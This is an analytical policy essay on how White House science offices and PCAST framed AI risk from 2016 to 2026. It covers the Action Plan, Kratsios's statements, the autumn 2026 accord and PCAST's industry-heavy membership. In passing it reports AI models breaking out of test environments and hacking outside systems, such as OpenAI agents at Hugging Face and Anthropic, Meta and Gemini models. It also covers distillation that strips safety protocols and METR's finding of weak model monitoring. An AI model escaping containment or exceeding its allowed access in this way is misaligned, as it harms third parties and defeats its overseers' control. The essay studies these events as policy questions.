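There was no technical evidence that the danger had shrunk. In September 2024 OpenAI had raised its rating of weapons-related risk to "medium" for o1, a model trained to reason through problems at length. On the day of the repeal, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model that anyone could download. The new administration chose to race China, though this kind of evidence could also have supported more caution at home.

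*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* came out on 23 July 2025. OSTP had a large role in it, although accounts of the authorship differ. McKenzie (2026), in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*, names Kratsios and David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and crypto, as co-authors. *Inside White House AI Policy*, from the podcast Law Disrupted, credits Sriram Krishnan with largely developing the plan. The accounts are compatible, since Trump had announced Krishnan's post as one at OSTP. The All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and a coalition of legislators and technology investors hosted the launch (Fortune, 2025), which gives a sense of the plan's priorities.

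The plan's 28 pages are mostly about innovation, infrastructure and exports. It presents heavy regulation as a threat and tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. It does not describe discrimination by automated systems, the Blueprint's main subject, as a danger to citizens. It addresses "top-down ideological bias" instead, saying the government should buy language models only from developers whose systems are free from it.

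Some of Biden's concerns remain in the plan, which warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, to lead tests of frontier models for these dangers with their developers and other agencies, and to examine Chinese models. Its biosecurity section continues the effort on DNA screening.

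The plan also treats control as an engineering problem. It states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes their behaviour hard to predict, which is a drawback where lives are at stake. It proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control and resistance to attack. It does not explicitly mention models that deceive their operators, the third danger in Biden's definition.

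Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told a hearing in January 2026 that the plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Her examples were sexual images that the chatbot Grok had generated without people's consent, and chatbots that had encouraged suicide. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairing the hearing, praised the plan for assigning CAISI to evaluate frontier models. Both descriptions are accurate. The plan devotes little space to risk, but its passage on evaluation specifies which body should test models and for what. That passage sets no deadline and requires nothing of developers.

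### Kratsios in 2026

At the same hearing, on 14 January 2026, Kratsios said the administration was approaching AI "not with fear, but with responsible boldness". His written statement (Kratsios, 2026, in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*) reports progress on deregulation, nuclear power, exports and AI for science. It does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The obstacles he describes are red tape, foreign regulation and a shrinking lead over competitors. He told Congress that the government would continue to "push back against global AI governance".

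Obernolte and Brian Babin, who chairs the full committee, did mention cyberattacks that use AI. Two months earlier, Anthropic had already reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to automate most of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Kratsios was there to report on the Action Plan, so his omission of security risks doesn't prove that he thought they were small, but it does show what he chose to present to Congress.

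Kratsios's next major statement, a memorandum of 23 April, was about theft. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) quotes its warning that foreign groups, mostly in China, were copying American frontier models by distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. The newspaper describes the groups as breaking into American networks, but distillation needs only access to a model's output. Kratsios acknowledged that the copies do not match the originals' full abilities.

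Kratsios included a safety argument in the memorandum's commercial case, writing that distillation lets foreign groups "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". A copy without those protocols might explain how to culture a virus even if the original American model refuses to. He promised to warn American companies about such campaigns, help them coordinate and develop good defences, and look for ways to hold the foreign groups to account. These measures all protect American developers from outsiders, and none addresses what the original models can do.

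Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, welcomed the memorandum, which protects the company's products. The same concern appears in the policy statement of the June order on frontier AI, which promises to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" (Federal Register, 2026). This suggests a shared priority, but it doesn't show that the order took the concern from Kratsios's memorandum.

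By May he was speaking about risk more directly. In an interview with the journalist Julia Boorstin, transcribed in the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, he said that the cyber risk was "here now". He described Mythos, which Anthropic had announced the month before, as very good at identifying weaknesses in computer systems. He also presented it as an opportunity for defenders. He said future models might be equally good at things related to biological or nuclear threats, so the government needed to be able to test for many kinds of danger.

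Asked in the same interview what winning the AI race meant, Kratsios said "adoption, adoption, adoption". He also said that the agency responsible for a use of AI should regulate that use, with the Food and Drug Administration covering medical diagnostics and the Federal Aviation Administration covering drones. This works reasonably well when the danger comes from the use. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model whose hacking ability threatens a bank, a hospital and a power company at the same time, and none of those agencies is responsible for the model itself. Kratsios's answer was more testing capacity, but he did not say what should happen to a model that did badly in the tests.

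He returned to the subject in an interview with Luther Lowe at Y Combinator's Startup School 2026, an event for startup founders. According to Summify's summary, *Michael Kratsios*, he named cyber and biological risk as his two main concerns and thought earlier alarm about biology was somewhat overblown. In *The White House's Real AI Fears*, a summary by the software vendor MindStudio, his reason is that people had been warning about AI-designed bioweapons since about 2021 or 2022 and no such attack had happened. He still wanted the government to build tests for the risk. MindStudio's headline contrasts cyberattacks with "killer bots", but neither summary mentions Kratsios discussing loss of control.

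The lack of an attack is weak evidence about biological risk from the models of 2026, because those of 2021 could not have helped much with a weapon. Developers also changed their own assessments during that period. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July. Kratsios's argument is stronger against people who predicted an early attack than against those who expected the danger to grow as models improved.

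He also argued against fixed thresholds, such as the amount of computing power that had triggered reporting under Biden's order, because models improve quickly and governments find it politically hard to change a threshold once they have set it. The objection has merit, since a smaller model may later match the abilities of a larger one and escape the rule. But a fixed threshold lets a company know beforehand whether the rule applies to it. Testing for abilities can catch those smaller models, but only with the right tests. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) made that point about the June order, arguing that officials should look beyond hacking to weapons and to AI that speeds up AI research, and should include models that companies use only internally.

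### How loss of control returned

None of Kratsios's known statements about risk from the first half of 2026 mention loss of control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned, treats it as a kind of malfunction, separate from deliberate misuse, as the Center for American Progress notes.

The word "controllable" reappeared in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June and addressed to the science adviser, among other officials. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents cannot have prompted it, because that happened in July. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* says the memorandum directed security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked certain restrictions from the Biden years. A military that wants to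 rely on AI has reasons to want it to follow orders even without an incident like the break-in.

The word "control" may also reflect a dispute with Anthropic. Boorstin noted that the company did not want the military to use its models without restrictions, and that the Pentagon had responded by blacklisting it as a supply chain risk. To defence officials, control could therefore mean being free of a supplier's conditions as well as keeping a model within its task.

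The word took on its narrower meaning because of the summer's incidents. A few days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reported that two of its models had left their test environment and hacked other systems, according to SiliconANGLE. Members of Congress called for a government-held "kill switch". Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter in August that Meta was the third large developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing.

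On 29 September Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies signed the accord, a voluntary pledge. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check them and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. These controls are company procedures, which may or may not keep a model in check. Trump called the pledge "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

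Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In mid-October, NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance, which formally defines a "control incident". Biden's Order 14110 had described an ability that a model might have. The 2026 guidance goes further by telling companies how to recognise an incident and what to do after it. The government's most precise public description of the danger therefore came from NIST and security agencies rather than OSTP.

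### New evidence or political priorities

These changes may have happened because officials described new dangers as AI became able to cause them, or because each president described the dangers that suited his programme. Timing helps to distinguish the two explanations. A change soon after a technical advance is hard to attribute to an election if the president stayed the same, and scientific progress is unlikely to explain a change made on inauguration day.

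The move from the Blueprint to Order 14110 fits the first pattern. Biden was president throughout, and his commitment to civil rights had not weakened, but by the time of the order GPT-4 had been released and leading developers were warning about their own products. The evidence was uneven. Testers had found GPT-4 poor at copying itself, so the order's language on human control of AI rested mainly on expert predictions. Some critics also thought that large companies welcomed rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

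Politics explains the January 2025 repeal much better than new evidence does. Trump had promised it during the campaign, and no new finding had made the models look safer. Politics also explains why discrimination disappeared from the list of dangers between the Blueprint and the Action Plan, even though hiring software had not become fairer. The Trump administration regarded much of the earlier work on bias as ideology and worried instead about models that lean left.

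The strongest case that evidence changes how an administration describes AI risk comes from within Trump's second term. Kratsios did not mention cyberattacks when he addressed Congress on AI in January 2026, but in May, while holding the same office, he described the risk as present. The Mythos model appeared between the two statements. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes it as the first model to "trigger panic" and notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it, which made the problem harder to dismiss as one company's marketing. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) also describes a shift from giving companies a relatively free hand to a "more cautious, custodial stance".

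The shift was smaller than some coverage implied. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls May's new testing agreements a sharp change from innovation without guardrails, but ten months earlier the Action Plan had already told CAISI to test frontier models with their developers. Mythos made officials act on that instruction, which had drawn little attention. The June order then revived some of what Trump had repealed, and the Congressional Research Service points out that several of the order's tasks resemble those in Order 14110.

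Both explanations apply to the autumn of 2026. The incidents were real, and the government responded to them within months. But the accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, at a meeting that Rugaber and colleagues describe as aimed at Americans' fears about AI. Local opposition to data centres had spread across both parties. These pressures gave the president reason to show concern about AI even if he had learned nothing new about loss of control.

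The two parties' remedies differ less than their speeches suggest. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI made voluntary promises to Biden in 2023 and to Trump in 2026, and both sets included outside checks. Biden made reporting compulsory three months after the first 2023 promises. Trump's accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

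## How much technical evidence the offices use

Five White House documents on AI from 2016 to 2026 differ widely in how much evidence they give for the dangers they describe. The older ones, which deal mostly with narrow systems, cite studies and real failures. The two most recent deal with frontier models and cite almost nothing, though officials may have had evidence they could not publish.

### What five documents cite

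The five documents are the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), the AI Action Plan (2025) and OSTP's April 2026 memorandum on the copying of American models.

To repeat the comparison, take each document with its footnotes and mark every passage about an AI system failing, helping someone do harm or escaping control. Then note what the passage offers in support:

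- measured behaviour: a published study of what a system did
- safety test: the result of a test for a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard
- incident: an event outside a test
- expert opinion: a survey, workshop or consultation

A recommendation to run tests does not count as a test result, and a bare assertion counts as nothing.

| Document | Measured behaviour | Safety test | Incident | Expert opinion |
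|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 report | Image models that confidently see objects in random noise | None found | Photo software that captioned dark-skinned faces "gorilla" | Five workshops, surveys of researchers |
| 2022 Blueprint | A sepsis model that did worse than its designers claimed | None found | Van cameras that penalised drivers for other people's driving | Panels and listening sessions |
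| PCAST's 2024 report | Racial disparities in tax audits | None found | None found | 18 people consulted |
| 2025 Action Plan | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| April 2026 memorandum | None found | None found | Copying campaigns, known from unspecified government "information" | None found |

The empty column for safety tests is the most surprising result, because developers had published some of their own tests since 2023. For example, OpenAI's account of how testers probed GPT-4 came out 13 months before PCAST's report.

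PCAST had a partial excuse, because President Biden's order had asked it about AI in scientific research and the council left national security to other reports. Its report has 262 footnotes, but none in the paragraph on preventing AI-designed toxins and pathogens. PCAST also gave no source for its view that using generative AI to replace people fully in real work was "largely in the realm of the far future". That forecast looked much weaker after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Biden's PCAST did not return to AI at length. Of the 19 reports, letters and statements it listed on its website, only this report has AI in its title.

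The 2016 report has more evidence, but its most precise figures concern AI's progress rather than its risks. On a well-known image-recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, compared with 5 per cent for people. The report relied on expert opinion for its view that general AI was decades away, but its own footnotes include reasons to distrust such opinion. One cites a review of technology forecasts, which found that forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. Another gives the range of expert estimates for when general AI will arrive, from 2030 to centuries away.

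The National Science and Technology Council had only thought experiments as evidence on loss of control. It quoted a research paper about an imaginary cleaning robot that might, for example, switch off its own vision so that it found no mess. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of OSTP's workshops and later co-founded Anthropic. The paper's examples were a sensible guide to what might go wrong, but an adviser could not use them to estimate how often it would.

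The April 2026 memorandum, by contrast, concerns something that had reportedly happened but gives readers little to check. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it rests on "information" the government has about the groups responsible. Asia Times quotes a passage about "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" the groups used to avoid detection.

Anthropic had given more detail, accusing three Chinese developers of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as The Next Web reported. That is about 670 exchanges per account. These numbers indicate how hard the developers tried to copy Claude, but not how much ability they gained. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the accusation. The quoted wording doesn't show whether the government confirmed such figures with its own intelligence or repeated what companies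 told it.

Some of the difference between the documents comes from their purpose. The 2016 report surveyed a field, while the Action Plan lists actions for agencies to take, and such lists rarely have many footnotes. Still, published research could easily have supported the plan's claim that researchers poorly understand how frontier models work.

More seriously, the method misses briefings and classified papers, which leave no public trace. An official who had read intelligence on Chinese laboratories could not cite it in a public memorandum, so an empty cell in the table doesn't show that officials were uninformed. Citations are also weak evidence that a study influenced a decision, since staff can cite studies that played no part in it.

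### Who can judge the evidence

OSTP's size has changed sharply with the president. It had about 135 staff late in Obama's presidency and about 45 in Trump's first year. By October 2022, its staff list was as long as it had been under Obama. Many of these people work on other subjects, such as climate, health or space, so the total is a poor measure of how many work on AI.

The office's AI expertise has depended on a few people who did not stay long. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, co-chaired the group that wrote the 2016 report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, helped write the Blueprint. Wade Shen, who had managed AI research at DARPA, was running the National AI Initiative Office within OSTP when PCAST wrote its AI report. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, joined OSTP in April 2025, worked on the Action Plan and left that August, within weeks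 of its publication. Kratsios knows the AI industry, but he studied politics and is not a researcher.

A handful of specialists can read a company's safety report and ask good questions about it, but they cannot repeat a month of hacking tests to check the company's answers. The White House depends on agencies such as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to do that.

ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. This is only slightly more than OSTP's 2023 budget, although OSTP does not have to test anything. The comparison with Britain may overstate the gap in what the two can do, because the American centre can call on the NSA and the national laboratories, though those agencies also have their own work to do.

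Its leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026) noted in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

CAISSI then stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set standards. Secrecy is reasonable for a test that explains how to get a model to help with a weapon, but it is harder to justify for every result, since the centre could publish a model's overall score without the method. Unless the centre publishes its results, a university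 scientist on PCAST cannot cite them in a public report, and outside researchers cannot point out mistakes in them.

### Ten thousand comments

The White House also asked the public for evidence. In 2016 OSTP received 161 responses to its request for information on AI, and its report said they generally opposed broad regulation of AI research. For the Action Plan it received more than 10,000 responses, according to the House committee's briefing paper for Kratsios's hearing in January 2026. The paper says the plan incorporates this feedback but doesn't break the responses down by subject.

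The total number of comments therefore doesn't show how many people were worried about safety, since many could have written about copyright, jobs or electricity bills. OSTP published the comments, so anyone could estimate the share that mention a danger from the models themselves by reading a random sample of 400. The estimate should be accurate to within about five percentage points, though identical letters from organised campaigns would need to be counted separately. It would still measure public concern rather than technical evidence. A science adviser could learn more from one engineer who had watched a model evade its safeguards than from a thousand comments expressing alarm.

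### What the public version leaves out

The 2016 report warned that AI would become harder to track if competition made company laboratories more secretive. Ten years later, a review by METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, gave a rare view of what outsiders miss. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined that claim with access to material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report.

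METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. It considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some of the withheld examples also led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

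This matters for an adviser who has read only the public version, because the president may ask whether Anthropic's next model will be safe too. If the risk is low because monitoring works well, the answer may be yes. If it is low because current models can't do much harm, each more capable model needs a new assessment. The public report and the full evidence could therefore support the same verdict for July 2026 but different advice for the following year.

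One review of one company cannot show how often this happens. Anthropic also allowed an outsider to see the withheld material and publish an unflattering opinion, so companies that do not allow such reviews may have larger gaps between their public and private evidence.

### How much evidence is enough

The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for a choice officials face. Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may allow harm to occur first.

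In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against drastic early action. They think estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too speculative to justify measures such as restricting who may build powerful models. Such restrictions also concentrate the technology in a few companies and could leave society less able to cope when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be useful whether or not the worst fears are correct, such as better defences against hacking.

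In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond to calls for firm proof. They argue that AI companies decide which dangers to study and what to publish, so a government that waits for proof gives them a reason not to look. The dangers that are hardest to measure then get the least attention, however serious they are. They note that the tobacco industry also called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, including model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reports.

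How long an office can wait for evidence depends largely on the kind of harm. A biased hiring program turns away applicants every week, so researchers can collect data, and a regulator who acts a year late can still help later applicants. With an engineered pandemic, the first clear evidence might be the pandemic itself, so waiting is much more dangerous, even if such a pandemic is unlikely.

The government's response to Mythos gives some support to both sides. Waiting worked reasonably well for cyber risk, because a company found the danger through testing before a disaster happened, and the June order followed within about two months. But that was partly luck, since Anthropic did not have to tell officials what it had found. Officials cannot count on a similar warning about biological risk from a company that has not run the right tests.

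The two camps agree on more than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make it a policy goal to reduce uncertainty. Narayanan helped write *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora, Chayes and colleagues, 2025), an article in *Science*, as did Venkatasubramanian and Alondra Nelson, who led OSTP for much of 2022. It recommends encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about safety, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what governments should do before the evidence comes in.

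Waiting for firm evidence before making policy makes sense only if somebody is collecting that evidence and letting others check it, so people who favor waiting have a particularly good reason to object to CAISSI's small budget and its silence.

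## How PCAST writes a report, and its 2026 commission on AI risk

The White House asked PCAST about AI in scientific research in 2023 and about AI risk in 2026. By the second request, the council had new members, most of them executives with money in the industry.

### From question to report

A PCAST report starts with a question, which often comes from the White House. The president can set it in an executive order, as Biden did for the 2024 report, or the co-chairs and members can propose a subject. The question's wording matters because the members are part-time volunteers, who have little reason to take on a related problem that another agency already handles.

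A few members then form a working group, which interviews outside specialists and drafts recommendations, mostly in private. Subcommittees like this do most of the council's work, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*. Staff from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre in Washington, largely prepare the reports.

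The draft then goes to the full council at a public meeting, as the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires. Congress passed the law partly out of concern that outside interests were advising the government in private. The government must announce a committee's meetings in the Federal Register, normally at least 15 days ahead, keep minutes and let the public attend. A federal official approves the agenda. The government can close a session for certain reasons, such as discussing classified information. The working group may meet in private only if it reports to the full council and the council deliberates on its proposals rather than simply adopting them.

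After the vote, the co-chairs send the report to the president with a letter, and the council publishes it. The Act gives the president a year to tell Congress what he proposes to do about a public report's recommendations, or why he will do nothing, but it sets no penalty if he doesn't respond.

The public sees mostly the end of this process, after the main choices have been made. The co-chairs, at least one of whom works for the president, can influence who joins the working group and which witnesses it hears. Staff decide how much space a danger gets in the draft, and a missing chapter is hard to add in a one-hour meeting. White House officials can also comment before the report is public. Any of them can change the result without overruling a scientist, so outsiders may find no open dispute.

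### What the Biden council did with AI

In May 2023 PCAST set up a working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, and Laura Greene, a physicist at Florida State University, led it. They invited public comments on questions that were mainly about disinformation, such as how people could still find trustworthy information once convincing fakes were easy to make, and how to stop machine-written messages from drowning out real voters. That May the council also heard from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li on AI in science, and from the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist Sarah Kreps on its effects on society.

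Biden's Executive Order 14110 then gave the council 180 days to report on a different question, namely how AI could help research on major societal and global challenges. Tao told the other members that the order had assigned AI's wider effects to other agencies and groups. According to the minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), the council considered the finished draft on 23 April 2024, four days before the deadline.

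The meeting took place on Zoom and lasted an hour. Arati Prabhakar, who was both Biden's science adviser and a co-chair of the council, opened the session by describing the White House's work on AI. Tao went through eight fields that AI was changing, including drug discovery, chip design and weather forecasting. Greene then presented five recommendations:

- share computing power, data and models more widely among researchers, with full funding from Congress for the National AI Research Resource
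- give researchers secure access to more federal data
- support AI research that brings together universities, companies, national laboratories and agencies
- adopt principles of responsible AI use in science, and have funding agencies require researchers to submit plans that assess the risks
- encourage new ways of using AI in scientific work

The request to Congress is the most definite of these, because it specifies who should pay for what. But a federal task force had already designed the research resource, and a pilot had begun in January 2024, three months before the vote, so even full funding from Congress immediately after the vote would have been weak evidence of PCAST's influence.

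Catastrophic risk barely came up. Frances Arnold, another co-chair, asked how open-source resources could also be secure, and Greene replied that this still needed to be worked out. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, suggested cryptographic signatures, which would show users that nobody had altered a model. Signatures protect against tampering, but not against a model that was already dangerous when its developer made it. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, came closest to discussing catastrophic risk when he mentioned biosecurity and said that OSTP, the National Security Council and NIST would be considering new tools for screening DNA synthesis.

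Members spent much more time on bias, data quality and access for smaller universities. The physicist William Press described asking a language model to analyse census data and then asking it how to check the result for bias. The model wrote code for the check, and Press took this as a sign that such tools can check their own work without the pride of ownership a human would have. Nobody in the PCAST minutes asked what would happen if a model had a reason to hide a fault.

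The council accepted the report unanimously, and no member is on record as proposing a change. One person, Brien Seeley, spoke for two minutes during public comment, which came too late to affect the vote, although the working group had taken written comments the previous year.

The council had answered its question on time, but there was a weakness in how the White House divided the work. Nobody asked the president's best-known outside scientists, who spent almost a year on AI, whether the most capable models were safe.

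### The present council

Trump re-established PCAST in January 2025 but did not appoint its first members for 14 months. In February 2026, members of Congress wrote to Kratsios and Sacks that there were no recent public records of the council's progress or membership. They noted that OSTP's account of its 2025 achievements did not mention PCAST, and asked for a formal report on the council's plans (Members of Congress, 2026). Five weeks later, on 25 March, the White House announced the first members, with Sacks and Kratsios as co-chairs (*President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026).

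Twelve of the 13 people appointed are technology executives or investors. The other is John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics. Scientific American counts seven academic scientists among 13 members in Trump's first term, and 19 academic researchers among 28 members under Biden.

The industry members have changed too. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) points out that in earlier councils they were usually senior technical or scientific leaders rather than chief executives. For example, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally, sat on Biden's council, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, sits on Trump's.

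Kenny Evans, who studies science policy at Rice University, told Scientific American that the membership usually reflects the president's priorities, and that this group was about what he expected from Trump. Greene praised Martinis and Lisa Su, the head of the chip company AMD, as outstanding in both science and technology. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, objected that the council did not have "a single biologist".

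Trump could still change the balance with the 11 places he had left to fill. The White House said in March that more appointments would follow "in the near future".

All 13 have some financial stake in AI, according to Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s first science advisors have a financial stake in AI*. Five of them (Sergey Brin, Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison, Michael Dell and Huang) had a combined fortune of $874 billion on 30 March 2026. These are the interests that Buntz found:

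| Member | Position | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | $216 billion in revenue last year, nearly 90% of it from data centres and AI |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive, AMD | Record data-centre revenue of $16.6 billion |
| Michael Dell | Chief executive, Dell Technologies | More than $43 billion in outstanding orders for AI servers |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | $37 billion spent on AI infrastructure |
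| Sergey Brin | Co-founder, Google | Returned in 2023 to lead Google's response on AI |
| Larry Ellison and Safra Catz | Executive chairman and executive vice chair, Oracle | A partnership with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion over five years |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | His firm has invested in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI |
| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder, Coinbase and Paradigm | Paradigm invests in crypto and AI |
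| Jacob DeWitte | Chief executive, Oklo | A nuclear power deal with Meta's data centres; his Oklo shares were worth about $513 million |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Data centres' demand for electricity helps it attract funding |
| David Friedberg | Head of The Production Board | Invests in agricultural technology and biotech; co-hosts a podcast with Sacks |
| John Martinis | Academic physicist; co-founder, Qolab | Quantum computing start-up |

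The members' combined fortune is a poor guide to how any one of them would fare under a particular AI rule. Much of Ellison's wealth comes from decades of selling databases, and Martinis has little connection to AI. The members' commercial ties are more informative. Zuckerberg and Brin have large holdings in companies that build frontier models. Huang and Su sell the chips, Dell sells the servers, and Oracle rents out computing power. DeWitte and Mumgaard hope to supply the electricity. If the government slowed the training of larger models, most of these businesses could lose sales.

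The co-chairs did not present the council as a safety body. Kratsios said it would focus on what new technologies mean for American workers and on keeping the United States in the lead. Taylor reported that Sacks wanted recommendations to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI.

### The October 2026 commission

On 15 October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter and agreed to commission a PCAST report on AI risk. Gold (2026) writes in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the report is to cover cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. For example, a model might help design either a vaccine or a virus.

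The 2026 commission is much wider than the cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409. It also puts loss of control before the president's science council, which the 2023 order did not do. But the phrase "model control and accountability" is vague. The council could examine whether developers can reliably stop a misbehaving model, which requires a computer scientist, or who should be held responsible for the damage when they can't, which requires a lawyer.

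The council has no biologist, which makes the biosecurity part awkward. Friedberg has invested in biotech, but that is different from knowing how hard it is to grow a dangerous virus. The council can make up for this with witnesses or new members, but it would need to bring them in early, because the people who plan the study also decide what it looks for.

The task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP story based on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. Gold reports that the 120 days began when the charter was adopted, which would make the deadline 12 February 2027. If they began with Trump's announcement on 4 October, the date given in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), the deadline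 would be 1 February.

The deadline applies to the task force, and PCAST has no known deadline of its own. But a PCAST report that arrived after mid-February would be too late for the task force to use in its own report. The Biden council took 176 days from the order to the vote, even though its working group had already existed for five months. Its successor has a harder subject and at most 120 days to finish in time for the task force.

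Complying with the advisory committee law takes some of that time. To vote in public by 12 February, the council would normally have to announce the meeting by 28 January. Its working group could not save time by sending a draft straight to the task force, because the group's meetings would then have to be open too. By early December the council did not appear to have announced a working group, witnesses or a meeting for this study.

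There are also signs of what the White House would like to hear. The task force's first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. Sacks said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", in an interview covered in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* in September. He may turn out to be right, but he said this a month before the council he now co-chairs was asked to judge whether those fears are justified.

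### Should people who run the industry judge its risks?

Some members would be advising on rules for their own companies. Google's Gemini and a Meta model had both broken into other companies' systems during tests, so any advice on accountability would directly affect Brin's and Zuckerberg's businesses, and both men would have reason to prefer light rules.

They might also prefer rules that mostly hurt competitors. None of the 13 runs OpenAI or Anthropic, the developers behind several of the best-known incidents of 2026. A report could favor Google, even if every sentence in it were true, by discussing Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police at length and Gemini only briefly.

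The reply is that industry leaders know things outsiders do not. Huang knows who is buying the most advanced chips, and how many. Brin can ask Google's engineers what Gemini did during the test, whereas a university scientist might wait months for an answer or never get one. PCAST cannot force companies to hand over records, so members who already have access could be an advantage.

These people do have the knowledge, but that doesn't mean they need a vote. The council could hear them as witnesses, as Biden's council heard Hassabis, and leave the conclusions to members with less at stake. Brin also has no obligation to bring Google's internal logs to a meeting. A head of research is often a better source of technical detail than a chief executive, though a chief executive can decide to release information that a researcher cannot.

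If a council full of AI executives concluded that developers might lose control of their models and needed outside checks, few people could dismiss it as alarmism, because the members would be arguing against their own interests. A reassuring report from the same council would persuade fewer readers, even if it were correct.

Federal ethics law offers some protection. Outside experts who sit on an advisory committee to give their own judgement normally count as "special government employees", whom the government expects to work no more than 130 days a year. A criminal law bars them, like other officials, from taking part in matters that would affect their own finances, but it covers only "particular matters", which focus on specific people or companies or on an identifiable group of them.

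How this law affects the AI risk report depends on what the council recommends. Advice to spend more on cyber defence across the whole economy would probably be too broad for the law to cover. The law probably would cover advice on testing the handful of companies that train frontier models, because they form a small, identifiable group.

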